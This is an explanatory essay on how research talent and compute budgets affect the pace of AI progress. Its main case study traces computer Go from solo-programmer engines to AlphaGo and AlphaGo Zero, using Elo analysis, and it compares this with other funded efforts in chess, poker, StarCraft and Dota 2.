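# How Talent Concentration and Compute Budgets Shape the Pace of AI Progress

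## Small projects, funded laboratories and the inputs to AI progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the people who work on a problem and on the computing power, or compute, that they can pay for. In the board game Go, both changed abruptly. David Fotland wrote his program *The Many Faces of Go* alone. According to his own product page, Smart Games' *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12*, he gave early versions to friends between 1981 and 1987 and released the first IBM PC version in 1988. It became a strong program. Game AI Forum's *Many Faces of Go* lists one author and a gold medal at Beijing in 2008, with twelve wins in twelve games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a professional player in October 2015, came from a team of 15 to 20 people, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Silver, Huang and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep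 neural networks and tree search* (2016) that the version that played the match ran on 1,202 general-purpose processors and 176 graphics processors, which do many simple calculations in parallel.

Fotland, a lone programmer, ran a small project, which here means work by hobbyists, academics or small sellers, usually one to a few people with ordinary hardware. DeepMind is a funded laboratory, a company or institute that puts a full-time team and a large computing budget on a problem. Several things change at once when a problem moves from a small project to a funded laboratory, and most disagreements about how the move affects the pace of progress are about which of those changes was responsible.

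### The inputs

Researchers are the first input to AI progress, and their number is only part of what matters. Talent concentration is the degree to which a field's most productive researchers work in a few organisations. Two fields with the same number of researchers can differ widely in talent concentration.

Compute has several uses, which compete for the same chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Run-time compute is what the finished system uses when it plays a move or answers a question. Silver and colleagues trained the first of AlphaGo's large neural networks for about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, but used different hardware for the match. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test ideas rather than into the final training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),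 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the research and development compute of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. The cost of training a laboratory's best model is therefore a poor measure of its compute budget.

Data, the examples from which a model learns, is the remaining input, and it depends partly on the others. Silver and colleagues had 29.4 million board positions from 160,000 human games, but when they trained a network on such games to judge who was winning, it memorised the outcomes and did badly on new positions. They then used compute to generate new data by having their program play against itself. Training on one position from each of some 30 million of these games nearly eliminated the problem.

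The inputs lead to capability, meaning what a system can do, roughly as follows:

```
researchers + experimental compute + AI assistants
        → better algorithms → algorithmic efficiency

algorithmic efficiency × training compute
        → effective compute

effective compute + data
        → capability

capability + run-time compute
        → performance in a game or task
```

The inputs in the top line together make up research effort. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. They report that the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

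Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. A laboratory that triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute has twelve times the effective compute, and should get the same capability as a rival that kept the old algorithms and bought twelve times the operations. This is a simplification, because gains from better algorithms may depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the algorithms for the first and largest stage of training improved by about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If so, some of the gains are available only to those who can afford large training runs, and a small project cannot make up for a lack of chips by adopting published algorithms.

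The diagram leaves out an arrow from capability back to the top line. Unlike a program that can only play Go, an AI system that can write code or analyse experiments adds to research effort.

In the large AI laboratories of the 2020s, all of these quantities have grown together. According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold (at small scale) to threefold for the first stage of training alone, and from 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process. These figures are uncertain, because total staff includes people who are not researchers and little is public about the training compute of models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share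 of spending that goes to compute for running AI assistants in the laboratories' own research.

### Measuring strength in Go

Games are useful for studying progress because they come with a scale. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts from the difference between two players' ratings the share of points that each will win. If the stronger player is ahead by D points, the expected share is

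1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a lead of 230 points should win 79 games in a hundred, since 10^(−0.575) is about 0.27 and 1/1.27 is 0.79. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Only differences between ratings matter, so ratings from separate lists are not comparable. Silver and colleagues fixed their scale by giving Fan Hui, the professional AlphaGo beat, his existing rating of 2,908.

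Go players also use an older system of ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then move up through the amateur dan ranks from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins, so a 3-dan who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, and the whole range spans perhaps two or three stones. The strength that a given rank represents varies by country. Silver and colleagues used the ranks of KGS, an online Go server, where one amateur dan is worth roughly the 230 Elo points in the example above.

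Their tournament among Go programs allows a rough check on the value of a stone, because some programs played both with and without a four-stone handicap, which amounted to three free moves under the tournament's rules. The handicap raised the rating of Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, from 1,929 to 2,526, and that of Pachi, a weaker open-source program, from 1,298 to 1,756. That is about 200 points per free move for Crazy Stone and 150 for Pachi. Crazy Stone probably gained more because a stronger player is better at turning a small lead into a win. The tournament also shows the effect of run-time compute. With the same trained networks, AlphaGo rated 2,890 on a single machine with 48 general-purpose and 8 graphics processors, and 3,140 on the large cluster, a difference of 250 points, or about one amateur rank.

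### Level and rate

When a funded laboratory enters a field, the record may rise once and then continue climbing at its former pace, or it may start to climb faster and keep doing so. People tend to call both "faster progress", but the difference between them starts small and grows very large over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that small projects have brought the best program for some game to 2,000 Elo points and add 100 points a year. In one scenario, a laboratory with a large cluster enters the field and immediately raises the best rating by 500 points, after which it still rises by 100 points a year. In another, the laboratory brings no immediate gain, but the rating then rises by 200 points a year.

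| Years after the laboratory arrives | Small projects only | One-time gain of 500 points | Growth of 200 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,600 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |

In the first year, the one-time gain is far more impressive. In year five, the two programs are equally strong, and someone who knew only the starting point and that year's rating could not tell whether a one-time gain or faster growth had produced it. By year ten, the program with faster growth is 500 points ahead, and its lead grows by 100 points every year.

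It is fairly clear that a one-time increase in a laboratory's compute budget raises AI capability once, and that faster growth lasts only while the budget keeps multiplying. On the general index of AI capability that Cunningham and colleagues use, each multiplication of training compute by a given factor has added a roughly fixed amount. A laboratory that multiplies its budget by ten and then holds it there gets that amount once. To get it every year, the laboratory must multiply its budget by ten every year, and Cunningham and colleagues name power and capital among the things that may constrain this growth.

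A larger research team finds more improvements each year, but the faster growth may not last. Cunningham and colleagues review evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that steady growth has required ever more research effort, because each further improvement is harder to find. Where that holds, a field that doubles its staff once and then returns to its earlier pace of hiring will grow faster for some years, then return to its old growth rate from a higher level. During those years, it is hard to tell whether the faster growth is permanent.

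Brundage suggests separating the two effects by no longer speaking of a single state of the art. A field has one record for small teams with little compute and another for large teams with a lot of it. When a laboratory enters a field of small projects, the headline record moves from the small-team curve to the large-team curve, which can happen without either curve getting steeper.

### Measuring a jump in years

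A jump is progress that arrives ahead of the earlier trend. To compare jumps in different technologies one needs a common unit, and the unit in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of historical technologies, is years of progress at the old rate:

jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years elapsed.

In the methodology's worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred "large". Because the elapsed time is subtracted, if a record stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day, the jump is zero.

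In the table, the program with the one-time gain adds 600 points within a year, going from 2,000 to 2,600, when the expected gain was 100. That is six years of progress in one, a jump of five years, which falls short of "substantial" even though 600 points is well over two amateur ranks. The program that grows by 200 points a year makes a jump of one year in its first year and about the same in its second. After that it makes none, because AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point of a faster run. Yet this program ends up ahead. The measure captures a rise in level but misses most of a change in rate, so a history without large jumps is no evidence that growth never sped up.

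The result also depends on how the old trend is defined. If the small projects had been adding only 50 points a year, the same 600 points would be a jump of eleven years instead of five. The shape of the trend can matter more than its slope. If a quantity went from 50 to 100 last year and reaches 800 this year, the jump is thirteen years on a straight line of 50 a year, but only two if the quantity was doubling annually. AI Impacts relies on a researcher's judgement of which trend fits, and that choice can change its results. It found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it divided them into several linear trends.

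Whether progress looks sudden also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a program gains a steady 100 Elo points a year while the human champion stays at 2,800. When the program is rated 2,000, its expected win rate against the champion is 1%. Four years later it is 9%, and four years after that it is 50%. There is no jump in the program's Elo rating, but its win rate rises by about 2 percentage points a year for the first four years and then by 41 points over the next four. At the earlier rate, that second rise would have taken about 20 years, so it amounts to a jump of about 16 years. Spectators follow the games won, which is one reason a champion's defeat feels sudden even when the program's rating has been climbing steadily.

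The size of one program's lead over another also depends on whether the comparison holds hardware equal. AlphaGo on its large cluster rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. The weakest version in DeepMind's tests of different hardware had a single graphics processor and rated about 2,200, as Brundage reads the chart, which cuts the lead to roughly 270 points. Even that comparison is rough, because this version had two seconds a move instead of five and still used more general-purpose processors than Crazy Stone did. If programs had previously improved by 100 points a year, a rate invented for illustration, the larger lead would equal about twelve years of progress and the smaller one less than three.

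## Computer Go from volunteer programs to AlphaGo

According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Programs overtook human beginners some time before 1987 and the best human player in 2017. For nearly all of that time, the only Go projects were small.

Few of the people who wrote these programs were volunteers, although no large company paid for the work. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which draws on a record of public games between programs and humans, credits the earliest programs to a few amateurs but notes that a growing number of programmers worked on Go full time from about 1990. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that most programs came from individuals, pairs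 or university groups. Individuals or pairs wrote Crazy Stone, Zen and Fotland's Many Faces of Go, which were commercial products, while Fuego and MoGo were university research projects. Pachi, also written by an individual or pair, comes closest to volunteer work because its developers gave it away with its source code, though they also published a conference paper about it.

These authors all worked on a small scale. At one event in November 2014, the programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. For their 2015 tournament, Silver and colleagues gave each rival program the best configuration it could use on a single machine, which meant 32 general-purpose processors for Crazy Stone, 16 for Pachi and 8 for Zen. None of them used a graphics processor. According to computer-go.info, an individual could by then hire a thousand processors for two hours or borrow an employer's for a weekend,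 but that was too little time to develop a program.

### One stone a year

Grace estimates that these programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. The evidence for the early years is thin. Fotland himself warned that early programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings and the figures for them are informed guesses. The Ing Cup, a computer Go contest that ran until 2000, provides a firmer record. Its winner could play for a prize against young trainees of about 6 dan, and the prize grew as the handicap shrank. These matches show uneven progress of a little under one stone a year. The handicap at which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but stayed the same for three years during another period. For later years, Grace could use ratings from the KGS server, where a version of Zen gained close to one rank a year between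 2009 and 2013.

One stone a year may be too high an estimate for the period in between. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against Taiwanese trainees who each gave it eleven stones, which implies a strength of about 6 kyu, according to computer-go.info. By 2015 Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS. That is eleven ranks in eighteen years, or about 0.6 a year. The comparison is loose because the ranks come from different scales, but a slower trend makes any later departure from it look larger.

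Go programs barely improved from about 2000 to 2006, even though processors got faster. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions with a formula, so a faster processor lets it search further ahead. This approach worked less well in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves instead of 80. Worse, nobody had a good formula for scoring Go positions, and searching further ahead is of little use without one.

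In 2006, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, used Monte Carlo tree search to get around the lack of a formula for judging Go positions. The program plays many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, from the current position to the end, where the rules determine the winner. It records how often each first move led to a win, then spends more of its next rollouts on the moves that have done well, while still giving some to moves it has hardly tried. The tree of examined moves therefore grows deepest where the results are best. More rollouts give better estimates, and many processors can run them at the same time, so Go programs could again play better with more hardware.

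In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, rated 431 Elo points, while the Monte Carlo programs Fuego and Pachi rated 1,148 and 1,298. Some of this gap is due to hardware, as GnuGo ran on one processor and the others on sixteen. But a large part of the gain from Coulom's method was that programs could make use of sixteen processors.

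Grace collected experiments in which programmers gave the same Monte Carlo program more and more computation. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, so a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. She thought this was consistent with hardware causing around half of all progress in Go. If programs improved by about 200 points a year, computing power would have to double every year for hardware to account for half of that. According to computer-go.info, processor power doubled every two years, which would cut hardware's share to a quarter unless programmers also moved to bigger machines, as many did for important competitions. The estimate of half cannot hold for the years before 2006, when extra processing power helped little.

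### From 2011 to early 2016

Zen had reached about amateur 5 dan by 2011. In 2013, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9-dan professional is a notional amateur 9 dan and four handicap stones are worth three and a half ranks, which would put Crazy Stone at about 5½ dan. Progress then slowed. Brundage notes that the highest rank on KGS rose more slowly in the years before AlphaGo than it had earlier.

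Neural networks ended the lull, and small groups were among the first to use them. According to a timeline from the University of Alberta, DeepMind and researchers at the University of Edinburgh independently built networks in 2014 that predicted an expert's next move. These networks chose moves directly from the board position, without search, and won 11% of games against Pachi and 12% against the slightly weaker Fuego.

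By January 2016 two other projects had combined such networks with tree search. One or two researchers at Facebook wrote darkforest, whose strongest version could use 64 graphics processors. It held a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached the 7-dan range, reportedly thanks to neural networks. Brundage concludes that progress in computer Go was already speeding up when DeepMind published its results, and that the programs in DeepMind's tournament were no longer quite the best available.

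### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but used neural networks to decide which moves the search should examine and to judge the positions it reached. Silver and colleagues trained the parts in this order:

1. They trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move, to imitate strong human players. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, when the best result from any other group was 44.4%. They also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts. It was right only 24.2% of the time but needed 2 microseconds for a move instead of 3 milliseconds.
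2. They let a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make the moves of the winning side more likely. After a day on 50 graphics processors it won more than 80% of games against the original. It also beat Pachi in 85% of games without any search.
3. They trained a value network, which estimates from the board alone who will win, on the improved network's games against itself. This took another week on 50 graphics processors. A single estimate was nearly as accurate as the average of many games that the improved policy network played to the end, at one fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

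During a game, AlphaGo builds its tree through repeated simulations. From each position it follows the move a for which the sum

Q(a) + u(a), with u(a) proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)),

is largest. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have the same average so far. The policy network gave one of them a probability of 0.4, and the search has tried it 99 times. The other has a probability of 0.1 and 4 tries. Their bonuses are in the ratio of 0.004 to 0.02, so the search turns to the less likely move next. A move that the network considers absurd gets almost no attention.

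When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate v with the result z of a fast rollout to the end of the game. It uses this mean to update Q for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The network trained to imitate humans guided the search better than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on a single best one. They therefore used the human-imitation network to propose moves and the self-play network only to generate games for training the value network.

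AlphaGo's developers tested what each part of the program contributed by removing parts and playing the reduced versions against each other on one machine with 48 CPUs and up to 8 GPUs.

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
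| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging DeepMind's advantage. With no neural network, AlphaGo was a mediocre Monte Carlo program, about 470 points below Crazy Stone, so DeepMind did not win by writing a better program of the old kind. The table also contradicts Brundage's claim that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search. The policy network alone was stronger than Pachi but some 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone. AlphaGo could, however, beat every other program without rollouts.

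### Brundage's adjustment

Google's announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), stressed that the program had lost only one of 500 games against rival programs while running on a single machine. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games on a much larger system, though he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Brundage argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before reading such results as a leap in AI.

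On hardware he used DeepMind's own tests, in which AlphaGo had two seconds a move:

| Graphics processors | General-purpose processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 (single-machine version in the tournament) | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 (version that met Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 (largest cluster) | 1,920 | 3,168 |

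AlphaGo running on one graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and Brundage thought it might be no stronger than the newest Zen19X. More hardware alone raised the same program from amateur to professional strength. Brundage adds that the same algorithms would probably not have been enough for superhuman play ten or twenty years before AlphaGo, and that a team first trying them ten or twenty years after it might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one leap.

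Brundage's comparison is correct but rests on an unusual point in the table. Adding a second graphics processor gained 557 points, more than all the later additions together. The single processor was probably a bottleneck, with 40 search threads waiting for one device to evaluate their positions. With two, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, on a machine that a determined hobbyist could have built. The one-processor version therefore understates how good the method was on modest hardware. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* came to the opposite view, that more computing power had improved AlphaGo only marginally. It compared the single machine with the cluster, which had 22 times as many graphics processors and was 250 points stronger.

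Brundage could not tell how much AlphaGo depended on the human games DeepMind had collected from KGS, or whether its rivals had learned from comparable data. The answer came with a later version that used no human games.

Brundage adjusts for effort, starting with the size of the team. Facebook had one or two people on darkforest, while DeepMind had 15 to 20, which he compares to the effort behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Some of the DeepMind team, notably David Silver and Aja Huang, were already experts in computer Go. He argues that one should expect such a group to make progress and be less impressed when it does. He would have found it more significant if DeepMind's existing program for Atari video games had achieved the same result in Go without changes.

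### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind kept improving the program for two years after the match with Fan Hui. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the successive versions, allowing each five seconds a move. The tensor processing units (TPUs) in the table are chips Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Result | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
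|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

More run-time compute cannot explain AlphaGo's gains after the Lee version. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,400 points higher than AlphaGo Lee and ran on a twelfth as many chips. Andy Okun, who reported from the May 2017 summit in Wuzhen, was told that the version that beat the top-ranked Ke Jie there needed a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation.

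AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. It used a single network to choose moves and evaluate positions, and it used no rollouts. During training, tree search picked better moves than the network would alone. The network learned to imitate those choices and to predict the winner, and the next round of search used the improved network. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design on human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within a day. This settles Brundage's question about data by showing that a program could do without human games if it had enough compute to make its own.

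In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 150 moves a game, that comes to roughly nine machine-years of computing, so more than a thousand machines would have had to play at once. By the same arithmetic, the 40-day run that produced the final version took about 55 machine-years to play 29 million games. These figures are too high if one machine could run several games at a time, but even a tenth of that computing was far beyond the means of a small project.

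Network design also affected playing strength. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games and combined each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a residual network, which came from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

### How far ahead of the trend?

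In a discussion of how abruptly advanced AI might arrive, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how surprising AI's progress in Go had been. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects mostly continuous progress, tried to quantify the surprise. He thought large gains had been possible because so few people had invested in Go before.

He first measured progress in handicap stones. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached 4 to 5 dan by 2012. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger than earlier programs, with one stone coming from greater run-time compute, and the final system was about eight stones stronger again. That put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to compute and ultimately estimated that DeepMind was five or six years ahead.

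Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance in sudden leaps, distrusted measuring progress in handicap stones. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that somebody who went back and converted everything to stones might have searched until they found a scale on which events looked predictable. He suspected that professional ranks lie close together in stones but not in Elo. He was also surprised by a lead of eight stones over AlphaGo, because he would not have been shocked to learn that even perfect play could not beat Lee Sedol if Lee had a nine-stone handicap. He doubted that the programs of 2012 had played at 5 dan under ordinary conditions.

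Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, the 230 points that separate two amateur dan ranks on DeepMind's scale. This answers the objection about units, since nobody has to imagine a game with fourteen handicap stones. But when he redid the sum directly in Elo, his estimate went up:

- The final system stood about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012.
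- At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
- It took five years, so the lead is 11 years.
- At least two of these years come from better hardware at run time, which leaves nine.
- Ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top, which leaves seven to nine.

He then gave ten years as his best guess, all things considered, without deriving it. AI Impacts also uses ten years as its threshold for calling a jump "substantial".

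Christiano calls the final system AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that also plays chess, but he links to the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929 in the earlier tournament, so his figure of 3,200 is about right. AlphaGo Fan has nearly the same rating in both papers, which suggests that the two scales match. The date is doubtful, however, because the tournament used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If the 2012 programs were one or two ranks weaker, the gap is 3,500 to 3,700 points, and the lead before deductions is 12 to 14 years instead of 11.

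The result is even more sensitive to the earlier rate of progress. GnuGo, at 5 kyu, and Crazy Stone, at 6 dan, are ten ranks apart, and 1,498 Elo points separated them in DeepMind's tournament, or about 150 points per rank. If programs improved by one rank a year, gaining 3,200 points at that rate would take 21 years, and the lead would be 16 years. At 230 points per rank, the lead would be nine years.

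Self-play inflation has the opposite effect. A program that learns by playing versions of itself becomes especially good at beating them, so its wins against an earlier version may exaggerate how much better it would do against unrelated opponents. Games against humans provide a check on ratings up to AlphaGo Lee's. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500, and a program rated 3,739 should beat such a player about four times in five, as AlphaGo Lee did. Above that level, games against humans provide little check because humans no longer win. AlphaGo Master's sixty straight victories show, with 95% confidence, that its chance of winning a game was at least 95%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 500 points. If its opponents averaged 3,500, the results establish a rating of at least 4,000, and the other 858 points of its rating depend on games between programs. With 4,000 as the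 end point and Christiano's other assumptions unchanged, the lead would be only about five years.

Estimates from five to sixteen years are therefore defensible before any deduction for hardware. Christiano's ten is a reasonable middle figure, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. He also deducts only run-time hardware, so the ten years still include the contribution of the machines that generated the final AlphaGo Zero's training games. There were about 500 of these machines, if 55 machine-years of play fitted into 40 days, and DeepMind's budget paid for them just as it paid for the cluster that played Fan Hui.

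### Compute, method and team

Extra run-time compute accounts for roughly a third to four fifths of AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone, depending on the baseline. The version that played Fan Hui was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. Its additional hardware contributed 959 of those points relative to the version with one graphics processor, or 402 relative to the version with two. The lower share is a better guide to what DeepMind's money bought, because adding a second graphics card did not require a large company's budget.

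The method accounts for most of the other 800 points. Without the networks, the program was much weaker than Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tests, even though it ran on 48 general-purpose processors and Crazy Stone on 32. AlphaGo was the first program to combine tree search, move prediction and learning from self-play in this way, and tests with parts removed show that the combination was worth far more than any one of them. All three existed before, and Scientific American held that AlphaGo contained no genuinely new insight. But the method needed a lot of compute for training. The three training runs took 29 days on 50 graphics processors and would have taken two years on two, not counting the 30 million self-play games or any failed experiments. A small project that had thought of the same design in 2015 could have run the finished program but would have struggled to train it.

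Run-time compute does not explain AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee, which came from method and training compute together. Better network design added 1,200 points, which indicates that method accounted for a large part of the gain. Its exact share cannot be determined from that test, because all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already used a great deal of compute to produce.

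The team's share is even harder to estimate. The team contributed by designing the method, so the 474 points credited to the value network already include its designers' work, and adding points for talent would count that work twice. Silver and colleagues list eight people who worked on the search, twelve on the neural networks and four on the system for measuring strength. Only Silver and Huang worked on all three. The team's size may have mattered because a pair of programmers would have had to do these jobs one after another. They might have produced the same program several years later, or given up.

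No experiment separates these possibilities. Such an experiment would need either a pair of programmers with DeepMind's cluster or DeepMind's twenty people with a small project's hardware. Later programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo don't provide this test, because their developers could read DeepMind's papers first. The closest case is darkforest, which had one or two developers and up to 64 graphics processors. It reached 5 dan, one rank below Crazy Stone's best. In this case, many graphics processors did not by themselves produce a program as strong as AlphaGo. But darkforest was still improving quickly when AlphaGo appeared, and its team differed from DeepMind's in experience and program design as well as size.

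## Other contests before and after large funding

Well-funded teams have entered at least seven other contests, and all except Dota 2 have earlier results to compare with theirs. The poker team was two university researchers with time on a supercomputer. A company backed each of the other teams.

| Contest | Before | What the funded team brought | Result against the earlier record | What the case suggests |
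|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Academics and small sellers, mostly on desktop machines | IBM: a small team and a computer with 480 chess chips | Beat the world champion in 1997, while desktop programs kept to their trend | Special hardware can raise the record without speeding up the field |
| Poker | University groups | Two researchers and 15 million core hours | Beat top two-player professionals in 2017; a successor won at six-player poker in 2019 with a thousandth of the computing | A large budget helped at first, and a better method then replaced it |
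| StarCraft | Hobbyists and academics in yearly bot tournaments | DeepMind: a dozen programs training together for 44 days | Above 99.8% of human players in 2019, when earlier bots had lost to professionals | Large gain, but on a different version of the game |
| Dota 2 | Scripted bots and little research | OpenAI: 25 authors and ten months of training | Beat the world champions in 2019; no earlier trend | Known methods can succeed through scale |
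| Stratego | Bots at amateur level | DeepMind: 34 authors and computing worth millions of dollars | Expert level in 2022; five academics passed the best humans in 2025 for a few thousand dollars | A better method can beat a larger budget |
| Protein structure | Dozens of academic groups | DeepMind: about ten researchers at first | About twice the usual progress in 2018 and a much larger lead in 2020 | A funded team can jump ahead in a crowded field |
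| ARC-AGI | Small teams in contests with a cap on computing | General models from the large laboratories | Laboratories passed the contest record in 2024 | Small teams can lead briefly by building on laboratories' models |

### Chess on special and standard hardware

Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, and IBM then hired the project's developers. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997 used 480 chips designed only for chess and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Rival programs for desktop computers ran on whatever processor their buyers owned.

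The progress of those rivals is unusually well documented. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and bases its ratings on thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, treated the trend as a straight line, and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend. The largest jump that it discusses, in 2008, was equal to four years.

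That year, some programs on the Swedish list moved from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer with 256 megabytes of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 gigabytes, and a new version of Rybka took the lead. Grace's earlier work on algorithmic progress, which AI Impacts quotes, helps separate the two effects. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Rybka also made a large jump on two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware, but its jump on the Swedish list was about 120 points larger. The new computers therefore probably account for about 120 points of Rybka's gain, and the program itself for the rest. Rybka was the work of Vasik Rajlich, a programmer who sold it commercially, not of a large laboratory.

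Because the list rates programs on a standard computer, it removes the advantage Deep Blue had and cannot measure what IBM's money bought. It does show that the match had little effect on the pace of other programs. Programs on ordinary machines did not improve sharply in 1997 or much faster afterwards, and IBM retired Deep Blue after its victory. This resembles Brundage's picture of separate records for small and large teams. IBM set a high record for large teams, while small sellers kept raising theirs until a desktop program could also beat the champion.

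### Dota 2 and StarCraft

OpenAI's Dota 2 project is the clearest attempt to win by scale. Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. Each team sees only part of the map, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned by playing itself. It played against its current version 80% of the time and against older versions otherwise. One set of machines ran the games, and up to 1,536 graphics processors then adjusted the network to make rewarded actions more likely. The project used an existing learning algorithm, but the size of the operation and the engineering needed to run it were new.

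OpenAI Five's main training run used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. It took 180 days of training spread over ten months. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although Berner and colleagues counted as wins 3,140 games that the humans abandoned.

OpenAI Five played a slightly restricted version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 heroes, a few items were banned, and hand-written rules decided what to buy. There was no earlier series of rated research programs to compare it with, so nobody can say how many years ahead of trend it was.

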